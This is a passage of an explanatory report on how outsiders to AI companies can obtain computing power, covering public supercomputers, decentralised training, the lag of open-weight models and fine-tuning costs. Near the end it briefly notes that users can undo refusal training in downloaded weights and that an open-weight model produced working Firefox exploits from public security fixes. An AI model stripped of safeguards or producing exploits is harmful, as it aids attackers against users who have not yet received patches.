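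Some governments plan much bigger machines. The European Commission wants "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each. In October 2025 the US Department of Energy announced that it would build Solstice, a machine of similar size, with Nvidia and Oracle at Argonne National Laboratory. Even with H100-generation chips, a machine that size could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in a month. Both plans depend on private partners, who will presumably want a good part of the capacity.

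Lambert's ATOM Project, a campaign for American open models, called in 2025 for at least one open lab with 10,000 or more leading-edge chips. A training run of 10^26 operations would occupy 10,000 H100s for more than nine months, leaving none for experiments. With newer chips, the run might take four months. Ten thousand chips is a sensible target for a lab that wants to stay a year or so behind the frontier, but too low for one that wants to reach it.

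Some governments could afford to train large models. The United States paid about $600 million for El Capitan, a supercomputer it uses mainly to maintain its nuclear weapons, and JUPITER cost more than three training runs of 10^26 operations each. A rich country could probably build a model near the 2026 frontier if it gave one team a machine like these for two or three years, with several hundred million dollars for staff and data. No democratic government has yet committed that much to a general-purpose language model. The frontier would have moved on by the time the team finished, so the country would have to keep paying to stay near it.

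### How much computing power is in public hands?

A 2025 study by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found that companies' share of the computing power in a database of AI supercomputers, which they worked on with Epoch AI, rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. Governments and universities held most of the rest. El Capitan, then the most powerful public machine, had 22% of the computing power of xAI's Colossus, the largest private one.

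A public share of nearly 20% is almost certainly too high. The database covered only 10–20% of the world's capacity, and public machines are easier to find because their owners announce them. Epoch AI later estimated from chip sales that the world had around 15 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. El Capitan, JUPITER, Alps and Isambard-AI together have about 85,000, or 0.6% of that. Adding the other public machines, including those in China and university clusters, might bring the public share to a few per cent. It has probably fallen since, because companies are buying chips so fast.

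Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the top five developers together probably used less than half. The rest includes chips that cloud companies rent to anyone who pays, so an outsider with $160 million could have rented enough for a large training run, at least before the 2026 shortage. Epoch AI expects the top developers' share to grow within a few years, and outsiders would then compete with them for a shrinking share of the total.

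### OpenAI stops being a non-profit lab

OpenAI is the one clear case of a non-profit lab that reached the frontier of language models, and it changed its structure to stay there. Its founders announced it in December 2015 as a non-profit research company with $1 billion in pledges, but it received about $130 million in donations.

OpenAI says its leaders calculated in 2017 how much compute advanced AI might require and concluded that they would need billions of dollars a year, which was more than donors were going to give. In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit company, controlled by the non-profit, that could take investment and give employees shares. Early investors could earn up to 100 times their money, and anything beyond that would go to the non-profit. Microsoft invested $1 billion a few months later.

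The change came between GPT-2 and GPT-3. OpenAI had announced GPT-2 the month before, in February 2019, and it trained GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, on a cluster that Microsoft supplied. A run of that size would cost roughly half a million dollars at 2026 rental prices, which a well-funded university group could afford. In 2020 it cost several million, and OpenAI was already planning much larger runs.

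Each later model needed more capital, and investors wanted ordinary shares. In October 2025 OpenAI turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, and dropped the limit on returns. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint the board. The foundation is very rich on paper, but a commercial lab builds the models.

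OpenAI's leaders also had personal reasons to prefer a company, including being able to offer shares to staff whom Google could otherwise hire away with higher pay. So the need for compute doesn't explain every detail of the structure. But donations probably couldn't have paid for GPT-4, let alone $50 billion of compute in a year.

### Ai2 loses its model builders

Ai2 faced the same choice in 2026 and made the opposite decision. On 12 March its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, announced his departure after two and a half years. The board chair, Bill Hilf, told the Seattle news site GeekWire that Farhadi wanted to do research at the largest scale, where companies spend billions of dollars a year on computing. Hilf said it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit", and that the board had to consider whether trying to keep up was the best use of philanthropic money.

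Later that month Microsoft hired Farhadi for its Superintelligence team, along with Hanna Hajishirzi, Ranjay Krishna and Ai2's former chief operating officer, Sophie Lebrecht. Hajishirzi had co-led the OLMo language models and was one of the lead researchers on the $152 million project. Krishna had led the Molmo models for images and text. Farhadi, Hajishirzi and Krishna kept their posts at the University of Washington, but Ai2 lost much of the leadership of its model building within weeks.

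Changes in Ai2's funding helped cause the departures, according to people who spoke to GeekWire. The institute's main backer is the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation set up under the instructions of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. GeekWire's sources said the foundation was replacing its general annual grant with funding for individual proposals, and would favour practical uses of AI over building open models. A foundation spokesperson said that Ai2's mission was unchanged and that the foundation was still developing its strategy. Ai2's programmes for 2026 were fully funded.

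A foundation of that size couldn't support a frontier lab for long. If it paid out 5% of its assets a year, the usual legal minimum for private foundations in the United States, it would have about $155 million for all of its causes, and one 10^26 run would use all of it. Hilf's doubts about extreme-scale work look well founded on these numbers, but they are a weaker argument against runs like Olmo 3, which cost a fiftieth as much.

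Lambert, who worked on post-training for Olmo, left as well. In Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*, he describes the Olmo models as far from the frontier, even for their size, and argues that their value lay in letting researchers study how training works. He thinks fully open post-training methods are about as far behind companies' methods as they have ever been, and that the gap is growing. Part of the reason is that Ai2 was slow to respond to reasoning models, although it had published similar work early, and a bigger computing budget alone wouldn't have fixed that.

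Ai2 is still building models, and in November 2026 it released Olmicro, a set of five language models with 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, along with their training code and copies saved throughout training. It designed them as a modern replacement for EleutherAI's Pythia. The largest has less than a tenth as many parameters as Olmo 3 32B.

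## Could volunteers pool enough computers over the internet?

An outsider that can't afford a cluster could try to pool computers that other people own. Millions of people have computers with fast graphics chips (GPUs) that sit idle for most of the day. Decentralised training can combine such machines in a single training run, and its methods have improved a lot since 2023. But the largest well-documented run, Covenant-72B, used only about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, around 200 times less than the 10^26 FLOP that would train a model close to the 2026 frontier. Its contributors also received cryptocurrency for taking part.

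### Why training needs fast connections

The simplest way to share a training run is data parallelism, in which every machine holds a full copy of the model. Each machine calculates a gradient from its own part of a batch of text. The machines then average their gradients, make the same adjustment to their weights and start the next batch. This keeps the copies identical, but every machine has to send and receive a number for each weight after every batch.

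That is quick inside a data centre, where Snewin, in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, puts the links between machines at 100 gigabits a second. Home connections can be as slow as 80 megabits. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out what this would mean for a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. At 32 bits per number and 60 megabits a second, one exchange takes

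2 × 671 billion × 32 ÷ 60 million ≈ 716,000 seconds

or about eight days. The 2 is there because each machine both sends and receives. DeepSeek's run had about 235,000 batches, so it would take around 5,000 years. To finish each exchange within ten minutes, the model could have only about 600 million parameters.

Distance causes delays too. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the Epoch AI researcher Ege Erdil explains that every connection along a route adds a fixed delay, and that light in a fibre-optic cable travels at two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. Erdil thought it almost impossible to train a frontier model on a network of ordinary computers. In a later analysis, Epoch AI is more hopeful about the connections and mainly doubts that anyone will gather enough chips.

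### Sending less, less often

DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, lets machines work alone for longer. Each one trains its copy of the model for H steps on its own data, then reports how far its weights have moved. With M machines, the average movement is

Δ = (1/M) × Σ(θ₀ − θₘ)

where θ₀ is the shared set of weights at the start of the round and θₘ is machine m's version at the end. A second optimiser treats Δ as a gradient and uses it to update the shared model, from which every machine starts the next round.

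With 500 steps between exchanges, the most the researchers tried, traffic fell 500-fold and quality dropped only slightly. The loss grows with the number of machines, because their copies drift apart between exchanges. Epoch AI estimates from later tests that going from one machine to eight has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase had the same effect, a network of 10,000 machines would need about six times as much compute as a data centre for the same result, though nobody has tried it at that size.

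Machines can also compress what they send. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called SparseLoCo, which divides the changes to the weights into blocks of 4,096 and sends only the 64 largest in each. Each change sent takes 14 bits, 2 for its rounded value and 12 for its position, so a block takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits instead of 4,096 × 32 = 131,072, a 146-fold saving. Each machine stores most of what it left out and adds it to the next round's changes, so a small change that keeps recurring eventually gets sent.

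Covenant-72B's machines exchanged these compressed updates every 30 steps. Compressing and spacing out updates in the same way would reduce the 5,000 years in the DeepSeek example to a little over one year, not counting the extra downloads when many machines take part. That is still slow, but other methods avoid much of the remaining delay by exchanging one part of the model while training continues on the rest.

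The effect of compression on model quality is hard to isolate because the finished models also differ in their data and training recipes. The loss in quality looks modest so far. Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1, Prime Intellect's decentralised model from 2024, would score about 98 on Epoch's capabilities index, similar to the score of a company model trained conventionally with about the same compute at around the same time.

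Companies also benefit from this research. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by a team at Google, adapts the method so that no group of chips has to wait for another that is slow or broken. In a simulation of 2.4 million chips, each failing about once a year, the chips did useful work 40% of the time as a single synchronised group and 86% of the time as sixteen loosely connected groups.

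### Splitting the model between machines

DiLoCo and SparseLoCo still require each participant to hold the whole model. For Covenant-72B, each participant needed at least eight B200s, which are newer Nvidia data-centre chips, and this rules out home computers.

The start-up Pluralis gets around this by giving each machine only some of the model's layers. Text passes through the machines in order, and the error signals come back the other way. The machines have to send each other the intermediate results between layers, which are large. In Snewin's example, each handover sends 67 megabytes when a model with 7.5 billion parameters reads about 4,000 tokens. Each handover takes 5 seconds at 100 megabits a second, or nearly three minutes for all 32 layers, and a training run needs hundreds of thousands of such passes. Pluralis designs the model so that its intermediate results fit into a much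 smaller set of numbers, which cuts each handover to about 0.05 seconds.

Snewin reports that the altered design performs about as well as a standard one at 8 billion parameters. The method should work better with larger models, because doubling a model's width doubles the data in each handover but quadruples the arithmetic.

The main drawbacks so far have been low speed and poor reliability. More than 1,700 consumer GPUs took part in Pluralis' first public run, in 2025, and they dropped out so often that some machines could average their results with only a tenth of their partners. A snapshot of Pluralis' dashboard during a 2026 run shows the chips working at 20.5% of their peak speed, compared with 40% for a similar model in a data centre.

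Other groups divide the work differently. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs*, split up a mixture-of-experts model so that no machine has to train all of it. Toth and Oprisa (2026), in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, give each block of layers its own training goal so that the blocks can train separately. In a small test, the assembled model's prediction error was 1.36, against about 1.32 for a conventional one. But in their simulations, quality dropped sharply once fewer than about 60% of the updates arrived in time, which is worrying for a network of home computers.

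Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out, because much of the work is generating attempts at problems, which machines can do independently with a slightly outdated copy of the model. In 2025, Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 run collected attempts from more than 800 machines, which together used about four times as much compute as the machines that updated the weights. However, the run started from a finished model by Alibaba. Prime Intellect then trained the larger INTELLECT-3 on a central cluster.

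### Epoch AI's forecast

At the end of 2025, Epoch AI put the largest decentralised runs at 6 × 10^22 to 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about 1,000 times less than the largest frontier models, such as xAI's Grok 4. But decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier runs were growing about fivefold. If both trends held, the gap would shrink fourfold each year and close in

log 1,000 ÷ log 4 ≈ 5 years

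Epoch AI gives five and a half years, which would fit a gap nearer 2,000-fold. Either way, the two would meet around 2031.

The time needed to catch up is sensitive to the growth rate. Epoch AI derives its rate of 20-fold a year from a total increase of 600,000-fold. If that increase took five full years, the rate would be only 14-fold a year, and catching up would take six or seven years.

Epoch AI doubts that the growth will last long enough, because each step requires many more chips. It uses two earlier networks to estimate how many a project might attract. The first is Folding@home, in which volunteers lend their computers to simulate how proteins move. At its peak it performed 2.43 × 10^18 operations a second. Running at that speed for 100 days would give about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly the compute used to train GPT-4.

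The other is Bitcoin, whose miners own about $30 billion of equipment and buildings. Their machines are useless for AI, so the comparison only shows how much money a decentralised network can attract. The same sum would pay for a data centre big enough for a training run of about 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

From these cases, Epoch AI concludes that decentralised runs could grow 50- to 5,000-fold. Even 5,000-fold growth would not close the gap if frontier runs kept growing too. At 20-fold a year, that growth would take just under three years. Frontier runs would grow almost 100-fold in the same time and would still be about 20 times larger. Decentralised runs would also lose some quality to compression and drift.

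### What 10^26 operations would ask of volunteers

Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP, which makes the target look easier to reach. At its peak speed, Folding@home could have done a fifth of that computation in 100 days, or all of it in about 16 months.

Folding@home reached its peak in the spring of 2020, when the pandemic gave people an unusually good reason to join. The project is still a decent guide to how many people might lend their computers. But its simulations split into separate jobs that a computer can finish alone, so it is a poor guide to how much training those computers could do.

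A high-end gaming card such as Nvidia's RTX 4090 can perform about 1.65 × 10^14 operations a second at the precision used for training. At the 20% efficiency shown on Pluralis' dashboard, about 350,000 of these cards would need to run day and night for 100 days to reach 10^26 FLOP. If people lent them for only eight hours a night, the project would need over a million. A card running day and night would use around 1,100 kilowatt-hours over the 100 days, so at 15 cents per kilowatt-hour its owner would pay about $160 for electricity.

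It may be possible to recruit that many people, and $160 is less than many of them give to charity. But it is a lot to ask for a model that would be behind the frontier when it was finished, and 350,000 unreliable machines would be a much harder engineering problem than 1,700. A big company might find recruitment easier. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Patent Proposes Paying Gamers to Let AI Train* (2026), Microsoft has described a system that would use the idle GPUs in gaming PCs and might reward their owners, though a patent is only weak evidence that the company plans to build one.

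### The runs of 2026

Covenant-72B, which the start-up Covenant AI announced in March 2026, is much better than earlier decentralised models. The table gives scores on MMLU, the easier predecessor of MMLU-Pro. Each question has four answer choices, so guessing scores about 25%. The compute figures are estimates based on the numbers of parameters and training tokens.

| Model | Released | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | MMLU |
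| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INTELLECT-1 | November 2024 | 10 billion | 6 × 10^22 | 32.7% |
| Consilience, first run | 2025 | 40 billion | 3 × 10^23 | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | 5 × 10^23 | 67.1% |
| Teutonic-I | August 2026 | 8.6 billion | unknown | 75.3% |
| Llama 2-70B (data centre) | July 2023 | 70 billion | 8 × 10^23 | 65.6% |

Consilience, by the start-up Nous Research, used about five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 and did no better than guessing on this test. Covenant-72B slightly beat Llama 2-70B on it with just over half the compute. However, it did worse on several tests of common sense, and its developers had better public data than Meta had in 2023. In *ImportAI 449*, Clark compares Covenant-72B to a standard model from 2023 or 2024. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, but the scores support his comparison. Llama 2 was weaker than GPT-4, which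 came out in March 2023, so Covenant-72B was probably about three years behind the frontier, compared with perhaps 15 months for the best Ai2 model.

The connections worked well. An average of about 17 participants contributed to each round, and they spent 20 minutes calculating for every 70 seconds exchanging updates. INTELLECT-1 had needed about 8 minutes of exchange for every 38 of calculation, with a model a seventh of the size. Lidin and colleagues give these times for download speeds of up to 500 megabits a second, which looks too slow for a 70-second exchange. With their compression settings, each participant had to download about 2 gigabytes from every other one, which would require nearly 4 gigabits a second. The run is therefore probably better evidence about linking small data centres than about linking homes.

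Covenant-72B also casts doubt on the growth trend. It used about eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 had 16 months earlier. That is roughly fivefold growth a year, no faster than growth at the frontier. At that rate, decentralised runs would reach 10^26 FLOP in mid-2029.

Several later runs were smaller. Pluralis-8B, which finished in 2026, took nearly 3 × 10^22 FLOP. Pluralis-13B followed in September and used only 62 billion tokens because, according to Pluralis' *What is Agora?*, it was a test of new software. In April, BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) described plans for a trillion-parameter model on the network that had trained Covenant-72B, but the model that came out in August, Teutonic-I, had 8.6 billion parameters.

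Teutonic-I had the best scores, and its makers avoided the problem of slow connections. dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* describes a 70-day contest in which anyone could download the current best model, train it further and submit the result. A submission became the new best model if it predicted text better by a clear margin, which happened 203 times in 2,163 attempts. Like the contest that helped produce Muon, this kind of contest suits peer production.

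But the improvements came one after another, so 100 participants training at the same time mostly duplicated each other's work. Participants also chose their own training data. The model's makers don't say what data they used or whether it included questions from the tests, so the 75.3% is hard to interpret.

### Is this peer production?

Covenant-72B resembles peer production in that contributors chose to take part. Anyone with the right hardware could join without permission, and at least 70 participants did at some point.

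The software also partly meets Benkler's condition that bad contributions should be easy to catch. It measures how well the model predicts a small sample of text before and after applying a participant's update. Each participant has its own assigned data, and an update that helps more with other data than with the assigned data gets a negative score, which discourages copying. But the pieces of work are large. Even at the H100 price of $2.35 an hour each, eight chips cost about $450 a day.

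Participants took on that expense because Bittensor, the blockchain network that hosted the run, rewarded them with tokens. Tokens have a market price, and peer production is supposed to work without market prices. Whoever controlled the payments also had power over the project. Covenant AI later left Bittensor, complaining among other things that the network had suspended payments to Covenant's projects, according to Value the Markets' *Covenant AI's Departure Triggers Sharp Decline in Bittensor's TAO Token*.

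Paying people for chips removes much of the cost advantage of a volunteer network. Someone with eight B200s can rent them to any AI developer, so a network has to offer about as much as the rental market does, even though it uses the chips less efficiently. Covenant-72B took around 260,000 chip-hours, judging by its number of participants and the length of its rounds. At an assumed $4 an hour, renting the chips would have cost about $1 million, and a university with that much money could have rented a cluster. Token payments can still bring in money that a university couldn't raise, as long as investors want the tokens.

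Other start-ups recruit contributors in different ways. To help train Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, people had to rent chips through the company's own platform at about $20 an hour, according to *Is this the future of AI?* in Tom's Guide. This made them closer to donors than to workers. By October 2026, when *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* (Thomas, Müller and Karten, 2026) described its coding agent, the company was selling training, computing and access to models.

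Pluralis, which has venture funding (Fortune, 2025), wants contributors to own part of each model and share in its earnings, as it explains in *A Third Path*. *Agora* (2026) counts 330 contributing machines in the Pluralis-8B run, most of them consumer GPUs. But Pluralis itself was supplying 92% of the computing power when the dashboard snapshot was taken, so a run can have many contributors and still depend on one company. The share may have been different at other times.

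All of these projects are commercial by the profit test. Truly voluntary efforts exist, but they are tiny. In 2021 about 40 volunteers trained a Bengali language model with around 18 million parameters. CrowdGPT's *Crowd-v1*, a community project from 2026, has about 660 million parameters, less than a hundredth as many as Covenant-72B. Its makers released it with random weights for participants to train from scratch.

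Universities could instead pool their clusters, which would need far fewer machines than a network of gamers' computers. In *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge*, Luo, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to about a billion parameters across several campuses. Training was stable, but they had to deal with firewalls, incompatible software and chips of different generations, and they consider these problems unsolved at larger scale.

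A single donor can currently provide more computing power than any of these networks has. In September 2026 the Marin project started training a model on chips donated by the foundation of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and his wife Lori. The model has 535 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active for each token. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes a plan to train it on 18 trillion tokens, which would take about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, five times as much as Covenant-72B.

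## How much do outsiders depend on models that companies release?

Most outsiders who want a capable model download and adapt one that a company paid to train. *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Hugging Face, 2026) counts more than 113,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family. Individuals and other unaffiliated developers accounted for 17% of downloads before 2022 and 39% in 2025, but they mainly compress, adapt and redistribute existing base models.

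### Who makes the leading open-weight models

Companies made ten of the eleven models listed in Artificial Analysis' *Vergleich von Modellen mit offenen Gewichten* (a comparison of open-weight models) in November 2026. Six come from Chinese companies: Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Xiaomi, Alibaba and InclusionAI, which is part of Ant Group. Three come from the American companies Thinking Machines, Reflection and Nvidia, and one from Mistral in France. The eleventh, K2 Horizon, comes from the Institute of Foundation Models, which belongs to a university in Abu Dhabi. A Japanese version of the page, *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*, also lists a model by the Chinese company Tencent near the top.

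K2 Horizon scores 18 on Artificial Analysis' index, level with Reflection's model and ahead of Nvidia's, so a well-funded university can match some of the companies that publish weights. K2 Horizon is still far behind the best of those companies' models, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores 46.

The earlier guess was that Ai2's Olmo 3.1 32B Think would score about 138 on Epoch AI's index. If so, DeepSeek's R1, which scores 139.9, reached that level in January 2025, eleven months before Ai2 did. Roughly eleven of the fifteen months by which Olmo trails the frontier are then a lag behind companies that release their weights. R1 is about twenty times larger than Olmo, though, so it takes much more hardware to run.

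### How to calculate the lag

To calculate the lag for each day, Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model available and finds the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that model. The lag is the time since that date. The four months and 8 points mentioned earlier are averages over January to May 2026.

To decide what counts as significantly better, the researchers resample the test results many times and recalculate the index each time. They count an open-weight model as having caught up with an older model if it scores higher in at least 5% of these samples. This rule is lenient, and the average lag rises to six months if the open-weight model must instead have the higher score.

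The choice of rule changes how far behind Kimi K2.6 appears. Moonshot released the model on 20 April 2026, and it scores 151.6. By the strict rule it was five months behind, because the first closed model with a higher score, Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), came out on 18 November 2025. But the two-point difference is well within the uncertainty. If Kimi K2.6 also counts as level with the models that led over the winter, the lag starts on 5 February 2026, when stronger models came out, and is only two and a half months.

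Epoch AI's *Open weights vs closed weights models* estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models lagged closed ones by three months. The later estimate of four months is weak evidence that the gap is widening, because it covers five months, while the earlier one is an average over almost three years.

### Unreleased models and private tests

Epoch AI can only score models that outsiders can test, and companies often have better ones in-house. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They assume that Anthropic's Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026, 114 days before the company released Fable. If an open-weight model matched Fable four months after that release, Anthropic would already have had the capability for nearly eight months. Open-weight companies also hold models back for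 testing, but probably for less time.

The gap may also be larger than it looks on public tests, because developers can train on similar questions. *How far behind are open models* compares results from nine public and eight private tests. It sets score thresholds on each test, usually every five percentage points, and measures the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open-weight model doing so. For example, DeepSeek's R1 crossed several thresholds 4.3 months after OpenAI's o1-preview. The lag is four to six months on the public tests and eight to ten on the private ones.

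The figure from private tests may be too high. Testers often run Chinese models on other companies' servers to protect their questions, and those servers sometimes lower the quality of the answers. OpenAI also had access to problems from one of the private tests, FrontierMath, which could have raised its scores. Even so, six months seems a better guess than four for work that doesn't resemble a public test.

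Both methods measure how long ago the frontier was at the level open-weight models have now reached. Open-weight models could take more or less time than that to reach today's frontier.

### Why the figures disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the leading American models on popular benchmarks in July 2026 but was far behind in cybersecurity and mathematics, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*.

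*Prediction* (Dborin, 2026) shows that a single index can be misleading about how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier. The lag on Artificial Analysis' main index had been shrinking since mid-2024, and a straight line through the data reached zero on 3 December 2026. But the average lag across 18 separate measures had stayed flat at just under five months. On 3 December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

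A single release can also move the estimate by months. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, finds the widest gap, almost ten months, at the December 2024 release of DeepSeek-V3, which was not a reasoning model. *How far behind are open models* finds the smallest gap around the release of R1, the first strong open-weight reasoning model, one month later.

Cloutier and colleagues measure how long open-weight models took to match the first closed model of each "era". Open-weight models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers conclude that the time halves with each era, but three eras are limited evidence for that trend. Open-weight models also took six months to match GPT-5.2, which beat Opus 4.5 on the same tests.

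Governments pay particular attention to cyber skills because attackers can use open-weight models without a company's safeguards. Defenders have only until those models catch up with closed ones to prepare. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. The model matched a closed model released four months earlier on 70 short tasks, but only one released nearly seven months earlier in longer simulated attacks on computer networks. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reached a similar result for cyber skills but judged the model to be about six months behind in overall ability.

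Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that by October the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind closed models on Epoch AI's cyber index. An unusually large jump by the closed models in April may explain why the gap was not smaller.

| Source | Period | Measure | Lag in months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | General index | 3 |
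| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | General index | 4, or 6 by the strict rule |
| *How far behind are open models* | 2026 | Public tests | 4–6 |
| *How far behind are open models* | 2026 | Private tests | 8–10 |
| yaroslavvb | June 2026 | Artificial Analysis' index | 3.4 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Overall ability | about 6 |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber skills | 4–7 |
| Barry | October 2026 | Cyber skills | 6–7 |
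| Raschka | December 2026 | Earlier frontier scores | 3 |

### What outsiders can add to a released model

An outsider can fine-tune a released model for a purpose such as a neglected language or a medical speciality. Changing every weight takes roughly 16 bytes of memory per parameter. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, that requires about 560 H100s, not counting the memory needed for the text being processed.

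Low-rank adaptation, a method from Microsoft researchers, is much cheaper. It leaves each matrix of weights W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it contains 25 million numbers. If B has only 16 columns and A only 16 rows, they contain 160,000 numbers between them, or 0.6% as many. The hardware still has to hold the original weights, which for Kimi K3.1 Pro would fill 18 H100s even at 4 bits per weight. Most outsiders therefore work with much smaller models.

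Reinforcement learning and distillation can also improve a released model, and distillation is often the easier of the two.

Outsiders can also build software that lets a model use tools, test its work and try again, without changing its weights. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to attack the Firefox web browser. Its *Open-weight models* reports that the model produced working attacks from security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users, for about $1,000 each. The attacks depended on training that Z.ai had paid for.

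### A $16 training run

In January 2025 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, mostly at Stanford University and the University of Washington, released s1, a reasoning model based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. They collected 59,000 questions and chose 1,000 that were difficult, varied and well written. They used Google's Gemini to generate the reasoning and answers, and fine-tuned Alibaba's model on them.

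The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about 7 chip-hours, which costs $16 at $2.35 per chip-hour. The model's score on AIME 2024, a contest with 30 mathematics questions, rose from 27% to 57%, or from 8 correct answers to 17. Two of the extra answers came from having the software add the word "Wait" when the model was about to stop reasoning, which often led the model to check its work.

The $16 excludes salaries, earlier experiments and Gemini's answers. It also excludes Alibaba's original training run, which Epoch AI estimates took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, that is about 2.4 million chip-hours, or 350,000 times as many as the researchers used.

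The fine-tuning seems to have mostly taught the model to use mathematics it already knew. Training on all 59,000 examples took 394 chip-hours and gave about the same result as training on the selected 1,000. A thousand solutions can't cover much mathematics, though they can show a model how to work through a problem at length.

Researchers can test this by giving the original model many attempts. If it solves a problem with probability p each time, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

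1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem in one attempt has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64. In 2025, Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University used this test on models trained with reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up and often overtook them when both had many. The training had mainly made the models better at finding answers they could already find with enough attempts. Distillation did help models solve new kinds of problem, so some of s1's gain may have come from Gemini, another company's model.

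The gains in another 2025 study are harder to explain as new learning. Researchers at the University of Washington and Ai2 trained a small mathematics model from Alibaba's Qwen family with randomly assigned rewards, and its score on a standard test still rose by 21 percentage points, compared with 29 for correct rewards. Random rewards did little for Meta's Llama or Ai2's OLMo, so most of the gain seems to have depended on something Alibaba had already put into its model.

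Larger post-training runs can improve a model more. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai says that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all of its gains come from post-training. GLM-5.3 came out two months after GLM-5.2. An outsider with GLM-5.2's weights could in principle have made similar gains, but would have needed Z.ai's training problems, staff and hardware.

### Does distillation explain the small lag?

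Companies use distillation too, and some American companies say Chinese developers rely on it. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence DeepSeek had used its models' outputs. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. If distillation is the main reason for the small lag, outsiders who use Chinese weights also depend on American closed models, and the lag could grow if American companies got better at blocking such accounts.

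Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 on Epoch AI's index in January 2026, close to the 150.0 that GPT-5 had scored almost six months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about eleven times as much compute as Moonshot (6.6 × 10^25 FLOP against 5.8 × 10^24), though the estimate for GPT-5 is speculative. At the threefold annual progress in methods that Barnett cites, six months would account for a factor of about 1.7, leaving a factor of more than six. Distillation could explain part of that, but so could Moonshot's own methods and training aimed at popular tests.

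Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, thinks people who focus on distillation overlook reinforcement-learning environments, in which a model practices tasks and a program grades the results. Leading American companies pay huge sums for new environments, and Chinese companies can buy them later for much less. He expects Chinese companies to keep up wherever someone can build an environment that resembles a public test, but they may struggle more in fields such as law and accounting, where the data are private and the work is harder to grade.

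Anthropic's own figures give some support to the sceptics. It attributed about 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek, yet the two companies' best models in February 2026 scored almost the same on Epoch AI's index (147.4 and 146.5). DeepSeek may have used accounts that Anthropic missed, or distilled other models. But if copying from Claude were the main source of progress, MiniMax should have had a clearer lead.

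Distillation probably shortens the lag by a few months at most. Chinese companies still have to train strong base models, and DeepSeek and Moonshot have published methods that other developers use.

### How secure is the supply?

A developer can't take back a model's weights once people have copied them, so outsiders need companies only for new models. But outsiders want new models often. According to Hugging Face, active interest in an open model lasts about six weeks on average.

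A company may stop releasing the weights of its leading models for safety reasons as well as commercial ones. AISI points out that a developer can't monitor or ban users of downloaded weights, and that users can often undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Governments could also restrict releases. Mozilla says officials in Washington debated a ban on open weights in summer 2026 and decided against it.

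Some companies have already become less open. Meta published the weights of its Llama models for years, but in April 2026 it released Muse Spark only through an interface. MiniMax published M2.5 without restrictions in February 2026, then limited M2.7 to non-commercial use a month later. A university can still use M2.7 for research, but a start-up can't freely build a product on it.

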